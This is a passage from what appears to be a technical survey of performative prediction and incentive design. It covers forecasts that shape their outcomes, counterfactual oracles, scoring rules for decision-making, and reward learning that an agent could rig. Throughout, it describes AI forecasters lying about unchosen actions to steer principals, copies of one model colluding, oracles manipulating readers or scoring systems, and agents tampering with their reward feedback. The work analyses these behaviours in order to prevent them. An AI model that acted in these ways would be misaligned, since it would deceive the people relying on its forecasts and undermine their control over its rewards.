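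In a second version of the model, confident forecasts make an event less predictable, as when supporters of a sure winner don't bother to vote. If a candidate would win with probability 0.8 and the forecaster reports 0.8, the true probability falls to about 0.69. Chan counts 0.8 as the honest report because it was the probability before anyone published a forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues count a report as honest only if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the probability after it is published. A principal therefore has to decide whether the forecaster should report the probability before publication or one that remains correct afterward.

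### When training finds the influence

An incentive to influence the outcome affects a trained system only if training responds to it, and ordinary retraining usually doesn't. Suppose a model first reports a 0.2 probability of a fuel shortage, and this report makes the true probability 0.35. After retraining on the observed outcomes, the model reports 0.35. Further rounds produce reports of 0.3875 and 0.397, approaching the accurate report of 0.4. Each round fits the model to the latest outcomes without accounting for how a different report would have changed them.

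Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the forecasts' influence on outcomes is weak enough and the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved by at least some minimum amount everywhere). For the Brier score and a single forecast, the slope of $f$ has to stay between −1 and 1. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. Suppose every driver avoids a road when the forecast probability of a jam is above 50% and uses it otherwise. Forecasting a jam empties the road, so the retrained model forecasts an empty road, which causes a jam, and the cycle repeats.

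Much of the research on performative prediction starts from the opposite concern. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can have a much higher loss than optimal ones, and develop methods for directly minimizing the loss that results after the model has influenced outcomes. These methods suit a decision maker whose loss measures everything it cares about, but if a principal wants accurate forecasts, they would train the model to manipulate outcomes. According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025), most work still aims at stability because finding the optimum requires much stricter assumptions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictors that remain calibrated across a rich enough set of groups, after their influence is counted, are also stable under squared error.

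The choice of training algorithm can decide which of the two reports a model learns, even when the scoring rule is the same. Oesterheld and colleagues compare two ways of learning from forecasts that have already affected their outcomes:

- The developer can differentiate the score with the observed outcome held fixed. For the Brier score, the average update is then proportional to $f(p) - p$, which is zero at the accurate report of 0.4.
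- The developer can use a policy gradient. A report of 0.35 earns more on average than 0.4, partly because it changed the outcome, so training favors 0.35.

The policy-gradient case matters more for language models, but it arises only if a forecast can affect the outcome before the model is rewarded. AlphaBet, for example, learned from events that had already happened, so its training forecasts could not affect them. If a developer published a model's forecasts and rewarded it once the events resolved, the model would have an incentive to influence those events.

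A weak incentive may still be too small for a system to learn. The expected scores for reports of 0.35 and 0.4 differ by only 0.00125, which would about equal the standard error of the comparison even with about 20,000 independent events for each report. In the bank-run example, a report of 1 beats an accurate report by 0.036, which is much easier to detect.

GRPO would partly remove the incentive to make the event more predictable if a developer published one of several sampled forecasts and scored them all against the same outcome. When the forecasts are similar, a more predictable event raises all their scores by about the same amount, and subtracting the group average cancels this shared gain. If each forecast instead affects its own outcome, as in a simulation, the incentive remains.

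### Incentives that selection reveals

A learner can also start to exploit its influence after a developer adds a selection step around it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there. They test for this with a small task in which the learner predicts two random numbers. Each number has an average of 0, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance in the next round. The learner can therefore make its next task easier by accepting a larger error now.

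Ordinary gradient descent passed the test because it did not exploit this opportunity. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, large populations often failed. The loss function was the same, but the selection step compared learners' results, and a learner that happened to have made its own future easier looked better and so was more likely to be copied.

A second task offered a similar choice between reward now and reward in the next round, and the developers wanted the learner to maximize only the current round's reward. Basic policy-gradient learners passed, but selection again led to failures. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs without any selection. It usually repeated its last action, so it credited that action with rewards that the previous round had made possible.

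Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that predicts which articles users will click on. They assumed that showing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and that users who dislike their recommendations visit less often. Adding population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted faster. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so a test on less accurate ones might have missed it.

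One remedy was to rotate learners among several copies of the environment, so that when one learner made a task easier, another got the benefit. This reduced undesirable behavior in the first two tasks nearly to its level without selection, but it didn't work well for the recommender. The experiments show that selection can reveal the incentive, but because they all used small learners in artificial environments, they don't show how often this would happen with large models.

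### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Another approach is to reward only forecasts that cannot influence what they predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* for an oracle, an AI system that can act only by answering questions. They assume that the oracle maximizes its reward and may be clever enough to manipulate its readers into releasing it.

Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

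1. The oracle gives an answer, which nobody reads yet.
2. With a small probability, an erasure occurs. The answer then stays hidden permanently, and an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper score.
3. If no erasure occurs, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and its episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by predicting what would happen if the answer went unread. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this argument as a causal diagram. No path in the diagram leads from the answer through the actual world to the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make its predictions come true.

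Armstrong and O'Rourke also let the oracle choose an outcome to name as most likely and then state its probability. The simplest version of their reward adds a Brier score to a reward for correctness, the same formula that RLCR applied to language models' answers eight years later.

The design limits training data because the oracle learns only from erased answers. If 1% of answers are erased, 100,000 questions provide 1,000 training examples, and people cannot use those 1,000 answers.

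Its answers can also be wrong once people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned to predict almost perfectly the profits that followed when its prediction was erased before anyone read it. But for a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast, publishing a prediction of 6 raised the profit to 7.8. An accurate public forecast would have been 10.5, since $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$.

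This inaccuracy is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to be self-defeating. If an oracle describes the accident that would happen without a warning, people have a chance to prevent it, whereas a fixed-point forecast would describe only the risk that remains after everyone has reacted. The paper also proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the system's planning model, so people don't have to give up real answers.

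The guarantee for the original design depends on what happens after an erasure. If the oracle can manipulate the automated scoring system, it can earn a reward without predicting correctly. The principal also has to make sure the question still gets an answer. For example, an oracle asked whether a medical treatment works can be scored only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment without having read the oracle's opinion.

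Armstrong and O'Rourke warn a principal who loses an answer against asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle could anticipate this. It would then predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, and the outcome would again depend on a published forecast. The principal therefore has to do without an answer in the cases used to train the oracle, even if the question is urgent.

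## Forecasts used to choose an action

A forecast often changes the outcome it predicts because someone acts on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be accurate for these patients, because any forecast above 70% gets them the care and makes the true chance 20%, while any other leaves it at 90%. The forecast with the best expected Brier score is exactly 70%, which denies them the care. It scores −0.13, while every forecast that gets them the care scores below −0.41.

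The hospital can instead ask for a separate forecast for each action. A forecast of "90% without extra care and 20% with it" is accurate whatever the hospital does. Climate scientists make conditional forecasts like this when they predict temperatures under several pollution scenarios.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that an accurate conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose a government imposes restrictions when it expects an epidemic to grow. Asking for one forecast with restrictions and one without removes the influence that forecasts have through the government's decision. But if people also stay at home because they have read the forecasts, the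 forecasts affect infections in a second way, and there may again be no accurate forecast.

### Nobody tests the forecast for the other action

The principal takes only one action, so it can score only the forecast for that action. This gives the agent a new reason to lie. Othman and Sandholm introduced the problem in 2010 and gave an example that Hudson recounts. In their example, plan A succeeds with probability 0.5 and plan B with probability 0.25. The principal takes the plan with the higher forecast, and the agent receives the log score for that plan.

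| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Plan taken | Chance of success | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.25 (honest) | A | 50% | −0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 (honest) | B | 25% | **−0.56** |
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.51 | B | 25% | −0.70 |

The agent does best by understating A's chance of success. The principal then takes B, whose result is easier to predict than a coin toss, and never finds out that the forecast for A was false. Exaggerating B's chance would also persuade the principal to take B, but it would lower the agent's score because the principal tests that forecast.

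Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem for a principal who always takes the action with the best forecast. A scoring rule is symmetric if swapping the labels "success" and "failure" doesn't change the scores.

The convex function $G$ shows why, at least for scores that depend only on the forecast for the chosen plan. An honest forecast for a plan with success probability $q$ earns $G(q)$ on average, and the agent can steer the principal to that plan by forecasting 0 for the others. The best plan always earns the agent the most only if $G$ never falls as $q$ rises. Symmetry requires $G(0.25) = G(0.75)$, so $G$ would have to be constant between those points, which is impossible because a strictly proper rule has a strictly convex $G$.

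Each remedy changes one of the theorem's assumptions. The table shows the agent's expected payment under several rules, both when it reports honestly and when it instead forecasts 0.2 for plan A.

| Payment | Honest | Understating A | What the principal needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score for the chosen plan | −0.69 | −0.56 | One outcome |
| Log score divided by the probability of taking that plan | −1.26 | −1.48 | Willingness to take any plan, with known probabilities |
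| 1 point if the plan succeeds | 0.50 | 0.25 | A value for each outcome |
| 1 point if the plan succeeds, plus 0.2 × Brier score | 0.45 | 0.21 | A value for each outcome, and a known gap between plans |
| Log score minus an honest rival's log score | 0 | −0.22 | At least two equally informed forecasters |
| Minus the estimated inaccuracy | 0 | 0 | Several outcomes for the same forecast |

### Taking every action some of the time

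Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show that making honesty strictly best for every action requires the principal to give every action some chance of being chosen. The principal then divides the score by the probability with which it took the action. If that probability is $\pi_a$ for action $a$, the agent's expected payment is

$$\sum_a \pi_a\,\frac{S(p_a; q_a)}{\pi_a} = \sum_a S(p_a; q_a)$$

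The probabilities cancel, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the choice and does best by giving an honest forecast for every action.

Without the division, random choice doesn't make honesty the best strategy. Suppose the principal chooses the plan with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time. Under the ordinary log score, an honest forecaster scores −0.68 on average, while one who understates A still scores higher, at −0.60.

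To keep the forecaster honest, the principal sometimes has to take a worse action. In the example, this lowers its chance of success from 50% to 47.5%, which may be acceptable, but a hospital could hardly withhold care from one patient in ten for this purpose. The hospital could withhold care less often, but if it takes an action only once in a thousand decisions, it has to multiply the score for that action by 1,000, and 100,000 decisions would test its forecast for that action only about 100 times. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices, and may refuse to carry out a terrible action when the random draw selects it.

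Wang and Pfeiffer propose a way to avoid random choice in decision markets, where many people trade on forecasts for each action. Their mechanisms use ideas from peer prediction to score forecasts against proxies instead of outcomes, so the principal can always take the action that looks best.

### Paying for results

A principal can also ask the agent to recommend an action. Chen and colleagues show that this can reveal the principal's preferred action for a broad class of preferences, including maximizing expected value. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study which payments make an expert honest both in recommending an action and in predicting its outcome.

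The simplest solution is to reward the expert in proportion to the utility the principal receives. The expert then wants the principal to take the best action. But this reward alone gives the expert no reason to forecast accurately. An expert who forecasts 0.9 for plan A and 0.1 for plan B also gets the principal to take A, and expects the same 0.5 points as an honest expert.

Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a small strictly proper score for the chosen action. If the principal knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount $\Delta$, it can add $\Delta$ times a score that ranges from 0 to 1. The added score is too small to offset the expert's loss from steering the principal to a worse action, but it makes the accurate forecast for the best action strictly better than any other. In the example, the gap is 0.25, so a weight of 0.2 is small enough.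 An expert who exaggerates A's chance as 0.9 now expects 0.42 points, while an honest one expects 0.45.

When each plan can only succeed or fail, the principal doesn't need to know the gap between the plans. The principal can use the RLCR reward, which is one point for success plus the full Brier score. Its expected value for an honest forecast is $q^2$, where $q$ is the chosen plan's probability of success. This rises with $q$, so the expert does best by steering the principal to the plan most likely to succeed, however close the alternatives are.

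The gap matters when there are more possible outcomes. Suppose a cure is worth 1, an improvement 0.5 and no change 0. One operation always brings an improvement, and another cures half of the patients and does nothing for the rest. Both have an expected utility of 0.5, but the first is more predictable. If the expert earned more for an accurate forecast of the predictable operation, they would recommend that operation even when the other was slightly better.

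Results-based payment works only if the principal can judge the results. Hudson objects that a utility function is often hard to specify, and that an outcome may change the principal's values or ability to report them. For example, an adviser paid for patients' satisfaction would gain by recommending a drug that makes them satisfied with anything. In the simplest version, though, the principal rates only the outcome that occurs, which may be easier than comparing long lists of possible outcomes and their probabilities before choosing.

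### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson removes the incentive without putting a value on outcomes, by asking at least two forecasters about every action. If the principal takes action $a$ and the outcome is $y$, forecaster $i$ out of $n$ receives

$$s(p_{i,a}, y) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(p_{j,a}, y)$$

where $s$ is any symmetric, strictly proper score. This is the same kind of relative payment that Kilgour and Gerchak proposed for competitions. The payments always add up to zero, so if the principal takes a more predictable action, each forecaster's gain in accuracy is offset by the others' gain.

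When the forecasters disagree, the principal in Hudson's main version believes the most favorable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best on those forecasts. A forecaster therefore can't eliminate a good action by falsely predicting disaster.

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities for every action. An honest forecaster can't expect to score below zero, because no one has a better expected score than the truth. Since the payments add up to zero, everyone must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. This rules out both kinds of lie that could mislead the principal:

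- If both forecasters give plan A a probability of 0.2, the principal takes B and both expect 0. Either one can then forecast 0.5 for A, which makes the principal take A, and expect to gain 0.22.
- If one forecaster gives plan B a probability of 0.6, the principal takes B. An honest rival then expects to gain 0.25 at the liar's expense.

In every equilibrium, the principal therefore takes the best action and gets an honest forecast for it. With two forecasters, averaging their forecasts also works if the principal maximizes expected utility. With three or more, averaging may fail because one honest forecaster may not be able to move the average far enough. Hudson also proves that a symmetric rule can work for every set of preferences the principal might have only if it uses relative payments of this form, with or without an added amount that depends on the other forecasters' reports. Hudson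 concludes that an incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

Forecasts for the other actions can be inaccurate, but only within limits. If one forecaster gave B a probability of 0.01, the other could forecast 0.51 for B, make the principal take it, and win by being less wrong. Under the log score, any forecast for B from about 0.08 up to just under 0.5 is possible in equilibrium. A principal that wants better forecasts for other actions can choose at random among the actions it finds acceptable, without ever taking a catastrophic one.

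The method can also search a long list of actions. The principal can repeatedly split the list in half and ask what would happen if it went on to choose from each half, so 1,000 actions require about ten comparisons. The principal can therefore describe the actions in detail, which prevents a subtler form of influence. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about restaurants but not dishes, so a forecaster can still influence which dish the diner orders and make the forecast for the restaurant come true.

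### Unequal knowledge and collusion

A forecaster again has an incentive to steer the principal if she knows more than her rival. Suppose she knows that the true probabilities are 0.5 for plan A and 0.25 for plan B, while her rival guesses 0.4 and 0.45. If she is honest, the principal takes A and she expects to beat her rival by 0.02. If she instead reports 0.2 for A, the principal believes the rival's 0.45 for B and takes B. She then expects to win by 0.09, because her rival's guess about B is worse. She now favors the action about which her rival is most mistaken, whether or not its outcome is more predictable.

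Forecasters who care only about their payments can't all gain by colluding, because their payments always sum to zero. But if both understate plan A's prospects, each still expects a payment of 0, the same as if both were honest. Only the chance to gain by breaking the agreement discourages collusion, and this may not be enough if the forecasters share some other goal that plan B would serve.

Using two copies of one model makes it easier to ensure equal knowledge, but may also make collusion easier. A copy that expects the other to answer exactly as it does gains nothing by breaking an agreement to collude, since the other would break it too. Hudson's method avoids this during training by treating the rival's forecast as fixed in each update, but a model might reason differently after training.

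### A test with eight actions

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A separate, randomly generated network set the true probabilities. The principal had random preferences and was more likely to choose actions with higher predicted utility. To make manipulation easy to learn, Hudson included each forecast's effect on the principal's choice in the training updates.

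With ordinary scoring, the model became the most accurate about the actions the principal chose. But its average accuracy across all eight actions improved early and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility stopped rising. The model steered the principal toward actions it could predict. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and utility both kept rising, and the differences from ordinary scoring were statistically significant.

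In another experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate the principal. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of the model reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the incentive. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate version gains if the principal takes the action the two versions disagree about.

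The results were similar with the Brier score and when the principal averaged the forecasts. But the principal always chose partly at random, so the experiments didn't test the case in which it always takes the action that looks best. The two versions of the model also had nearly the same knowledge, so the results provide little evidence about forecasters with very different information.

### Paying only for accuracy

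In Othman and Sandholm's example, the agent lies only about the plan that the principal rejects. Boeken and colleagues show that, under some decision rules, an agent can also gain by lying about the chosen action. Suppose a company launches a risky product if its forecast chance of success is at least 30%, and otherwise launches a safe product that has a 50% chance. The risky product's true chance is 25%. An agent that honestly reports 25% leads the company to launch the safe product, and expects a Brier score of −0.25. An agent that reports 30% leads the company to launch the risky product, and expects −0.19 even though the company scores the false forecast.

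Boeken and colleagues prove that essentially no ordinary scoring rule elicits accurate conditional forecasts for every way of choosing the action. This is true even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and even if every action has some chance of being chosen.

Their second solution, besides adding a small score to the utility payment, is to stop rewarding predictability. The expected Brier loss is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, and only the second part gives the agent a reason to prefer predictable actions. The principal can't compute either part without knowing $q$, but it can estimate the first from repeated outcomes. If it observes $n$ outcomes after taking an action, and a share $\hat p$ of them are successes, it charges the agent

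$$(\hat p - p)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

Two outcomes are enough to calculate the charge. If the agent forecasts 0.2, the charge is 0.64 after two successes, −0.16 after one success and one failure, and 0.04 after two failures. If the plan's true probability of success is 0.5, the average charge is 0.09, which equals $(0.2-0.5)^2$. An honest forecast has an average charge of zero for every action, whether or not the action's outcome is predictable.

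The principal needs several outcomes from the same forecast. A hospital might get them by applying one forecast to many similar patients, but a government deciding whether to go to war could not. The charge also doesn't guarantee a good choice, because an agent that understates plan A and is honest about plan B is charged nothing on average, so it is indifferent between misleading the principal and being honest. If every action has some chance of being chosen, honesty about all of them becomes strictly best, and unlike with Chen and colleagues' method, the principal doesn't need to know the probabilities.

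Conditional forecasts also need less retraining. In the fuel-shortage example, a retrained model approached the accurate forecast over several rounds. Boeken and colleagues prove that a single round is enough for conditional forecasts, and that further retraining doesn't change them. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities, that forecasts affect outcomes only through the action, and that every action always has some chance of being chosen. The last condition is needed because a hospital that always gives extra care has no data on what happens without it.

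### Accurate forecasts with bad outcomes

Even a correct forecast can do harm if it leads to a bad action (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026, *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*). Suppose the hospital reserves extra care for patients whose predicted chance of dying is below 70%, because it considers the others beyond help. Two forecasts would then be accurate for the patients in the opening example. If the forecast is 90%, they get no extra care and 90% of them die. If it is 20%, they get the care and 20% of them die. Either forecast would look perfectly calibrated when compared with the outcomes. The Brier score favors the 90% forecast (−0.09 against −0.16) because the patients' deaths are easier to predict without the care.

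Conditional forecasts would show the hospital what the care achieves, but only if the forecasts for both actions are honest. An agent that understates plan A's chance of success can lead the principal to take plan B, which has half the chance, even though the agent's forecast for plan B, the only plan taken, is accurate. If the principal pays only for results, the agent may instead forecast 0.9 and 0.1, which are both wrong but lead the principal to take the better plan.

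Boeken and colleagues therefore treat accuracy and good decisions as separate requirements. If a rule made honesty about every action strictly best, it would meet both, because the principal could then choose well whatever its preferences. No rule can do this for a single forecaster if the principal always takes the action that looks best, because forecasts about the other actions are never tested. Such a principal can still get the best action and an accurate forecast for it, but only if the payment favors the outcomes it wants.

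## Learning a reward function the agent cannot steer

A payment that favors good outcomes requires the principal to say which outcomes are good. If the principal can't write this down as a formula, the agent can use people's feedback to learn a reward function, a rule that assigns a reward to every possible course of events. Developers usually learn the reward function first and then train an agent to maximize it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that does both at once. Such an agent can get more reward by influencing the feedback so that it learns a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

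In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, so the child gets a reward of 10 after the answer "banker" and 1 after "doctor". If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it does best by asking its mother, and so chooses its own reward function instead of learning one.

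### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Let $h$ be the complete history of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process $\rho$ gives each candidate reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ at the end of that history. The expected learned reward function is the average of the candidates, weighted by these probabilities:

$$e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R$$

The agent also has a prior $\xi$, its initial beliefs about which environment $\mu$ it is in. In the example, the environment determines what each parent would say.

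The process is unriggable if, after any partial history $h_m$, the sum

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\,e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is riggable, which means that the agent's actions can change the reward function it should expect to learn.

The process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that gives each environment its own probabilities for the candidates, such that

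$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

If the learning process is uninfluenceable, the agent can discover facts about its environment but can't change which reward function corresponds to them. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

The child's process can be of any of the three kinds, depending on the prior.

| The child's prior | Expected result of asking the mother | Expected result of asking the father | Kind of process |
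|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

When all four combinations are equally likely, the child can't predict which question will lead to banking. But if the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask still decides its career. This process is influenceable, as shown by the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". After hearing "banker" from its mother, the child is certain of the banker reward. Since the child could be in this environment, the rule $\eta$ must assign banking to this environment. By the same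 argument, the child's certainty after hearing "doctor" from its father requires $\eta$ to assign medicine to the same environment, and no rule can assign both.

In an unriggable process, the expected learned reward function is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. For every action $a$, averaging over the possible observations $o$ gives

$$\sum_o P(o \mid h_m a, \xi)\,e_\rho(h_m a o) = e_\rho(h_m)$$

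In the second row of the table, the probability of the banker reward starts at 1/2. It moves to 1 or 0 when a parent answers, but its average is still 1/2 whichever parent the child asks. Suppose instead that the mother says "banker" 80% of the time and the father 50%. Asking the mother then raises the expected probability to 0.8, so the process is riggable. The child expects a reward of 8.2 from asking her and 5.5 from asking him.

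### Why unriggable is not enough

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that an agent can manipulate an unriggable process. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays White or Black, and normally the agent earns 1 point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. After a swap, the agent still plays White when the coin lands heads, but it earns its point if White does not win.

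The swap changes which side the agent plays under each reward function but leaves each function's probability at 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent wins half its games when it tries and can lose 99% of them on purpose, the swap raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.99.

Armstrong and colleagues give a partial converse by constructing, for any unriggable process, an uninfluenceable one over a larger set of environments. Under both processes, the agent's observations have the same probabilities and every history leads to the same expected learned reward function, so the best policy is the same.

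The construction may need reward functions that nobody proposed. In the child's case, where the four combinations of parents' answers are equally likely, it assigns the average of the banker and doctor rewards to the environments where the parents disagree. Where both would say "banker", it assigns 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward. After the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the average is exactly the banker reward. Since the theorem preserves behavior, the chess player still loses on purpose under the uninfluenceable version.

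An unriggable process can also become riggable when the agent learns something new. *Why Unriggable Almost Implies Uninfluenceable* describes processes that are unriggable but influenceable as unstable for this reason. Suppose the child in the second row overhears its mother recommending banking. Asking her would now make banking certain, while asking its father would still give a 50% chance. If the child knew that its parents agreed, overhearing one would reveal the other's answer, and it would have nothing to gain by choosing whom to ask.

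### Accepting less under every candidate reward

A riggable learning process can make an agent choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 point under both reward functions.

| Action | Score under the banker reward | Score under the doctor reward | Reward function learned | Reward received |
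|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | **9** |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 point under either reward function, but the agent asks the mother because 9 is more than 1. It would do the same if asking the father were better by any amount below 9 points.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice when it follows its best policy. For every riggable process, some replacement set of candidate reward functions leads the agent to make one under the same learning rule.

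### Learning what the feedback would have been

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on feedback the agent cannot change. They give the example of a reward function written on paper in an envelope. If the agent has to maximize whatever function is on the paper in an hour, it can write its own. Writing on the paper achieves nothing if the agent instead has to maximize the function that would have been there had nobody turned the agent on.

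Formally, the designer picks a default policy $\bar\pi$ and works out what the original process would have learned if the agent had followed it:

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\bar\pi}, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \bar\pi, \mu)\,P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the default policy but not on what the agent actually does. If the default is to ask the mother, the correct reward function is the one she would name. The father's answer then matters only as evidence of hers. The counterfactual oracle, which earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads, relies on a similar idea.

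Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a grid of twelve squares. Money lies one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The money is worth 10 under the banker reward, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent asks a parent by walking to that parent's square, and the father's square is closer. Until it asks, the agent gives each reward function a probability of 1/2.

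The standard agent used the original process, and the counterfactual agent used the mother's answer as the default. The table shows the value of each agent's best policy. The experiment defines the true reward as the one the mother would name.

| What the parents say | Standard agent's best policy | Reward by its own measure | True reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
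| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, answer unknown | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to its mother to hear an answer it already knows, because the banker reward applies only after the conversation. In the second, it avoids asking because it knows the answer would be "doctor", and without an answer the money still counts for half of 10.

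If the learning process is unriggable, the agent never has a reason to avoid a free question. The value of the agent's best plan is a convex function of the expected learned reward function, so, as with a proper scoring rule, free information can't lower that value on average. This argument doesn't apply in the second case, because the agent can predict that asking will move the expected reward function toward medicine.

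The third process is unriggable, but the standard agent still loses about half of the true reward. The agent asks the closer parent, whose answer differs from the mother's half the time.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Whether a reward-learning process is uninfluenceable depends on the agent's prior, so a designer can't establish this by examining the learning rule alone. Suppose a child chooses a career by asking one of its parents. If it wrongly believes that they always agree, it has no incentive to ask one rather than the other, but when they disagree, its choice of whom to ask still determines its career.

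The guarantee also doesn't make the learned reward function correct. A process that always returns the banker reward regardless of feedback is uninfluenceable, and so is one that learns the opinion of a mother who gives bad advice.

The correct reward function may be unclear, because people's preferences change and AI systems can influence them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. Showing them to him gives a reward of −100 at the first step and +100 at every later step, so a system that maximizes his approval over more than two steps will convert him. A system that sticks to his initial preferences won't, but if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them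 to him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

The counterfactual method also requires the designer to model what feedback a person would have given without the agent. This can be calculated on a grid, but it is much harder to predict for a real person. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the designer must also define terms such as "asking" and "parent" rigorously in advance. A learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

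### Feedback tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study the same problem in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They call it feedback tampering, which means that an agent improperly influences the training of its reward function. They call a process "uninfluenceable" if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does. Armstrong and colleagues would call such a process unriggable, and the chess player's process meets that condition. The two designs Everitt and colleagues propose are stronger because they make the reward function a fact outside the agent's control.

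Their example is an agent that moves objects to a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can correct the mistake by visiting the user, or change the rewards by stepping on two special tiles. A standard agent uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both.

Under direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. If the agent knows the user is trustworthy, it visits the user and then collects diamonds. The designer has to specify how feedback relates to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so can't learn the relationship from data. If the designer's model treats answers given under pressure like any others, the agent will believe them.

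The counterfactual design avoids this problem if the agent can learn how users respond to its behavior. For example, the agent can predict that the user would have corrected the reward function if the agent had followed a default policy of visiting the user and staying there. But the agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under that policy.

Both designs leave the agent with an incentive to seek information, which is usually desirable. However, Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might forcefully interrogate a user to learn their preferences sooner. They also suggest having the agent plan as though its current learning process will never change, so that it has no reason to resist if the user later repairs or replaces that process.

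### Removing one route to the reward

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the counterfactual approach beyond feedback. The designer marks part of the environment, such as a person's political beliefs, as delicate, meaning that it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. The agent then maximizes only the part of its effect on the reward that doesn't pass through the delicate part. Farquhar and colleagues treat the method of Armstrong and colleagues as a special case in which the delicate part is the learning of the reward function.

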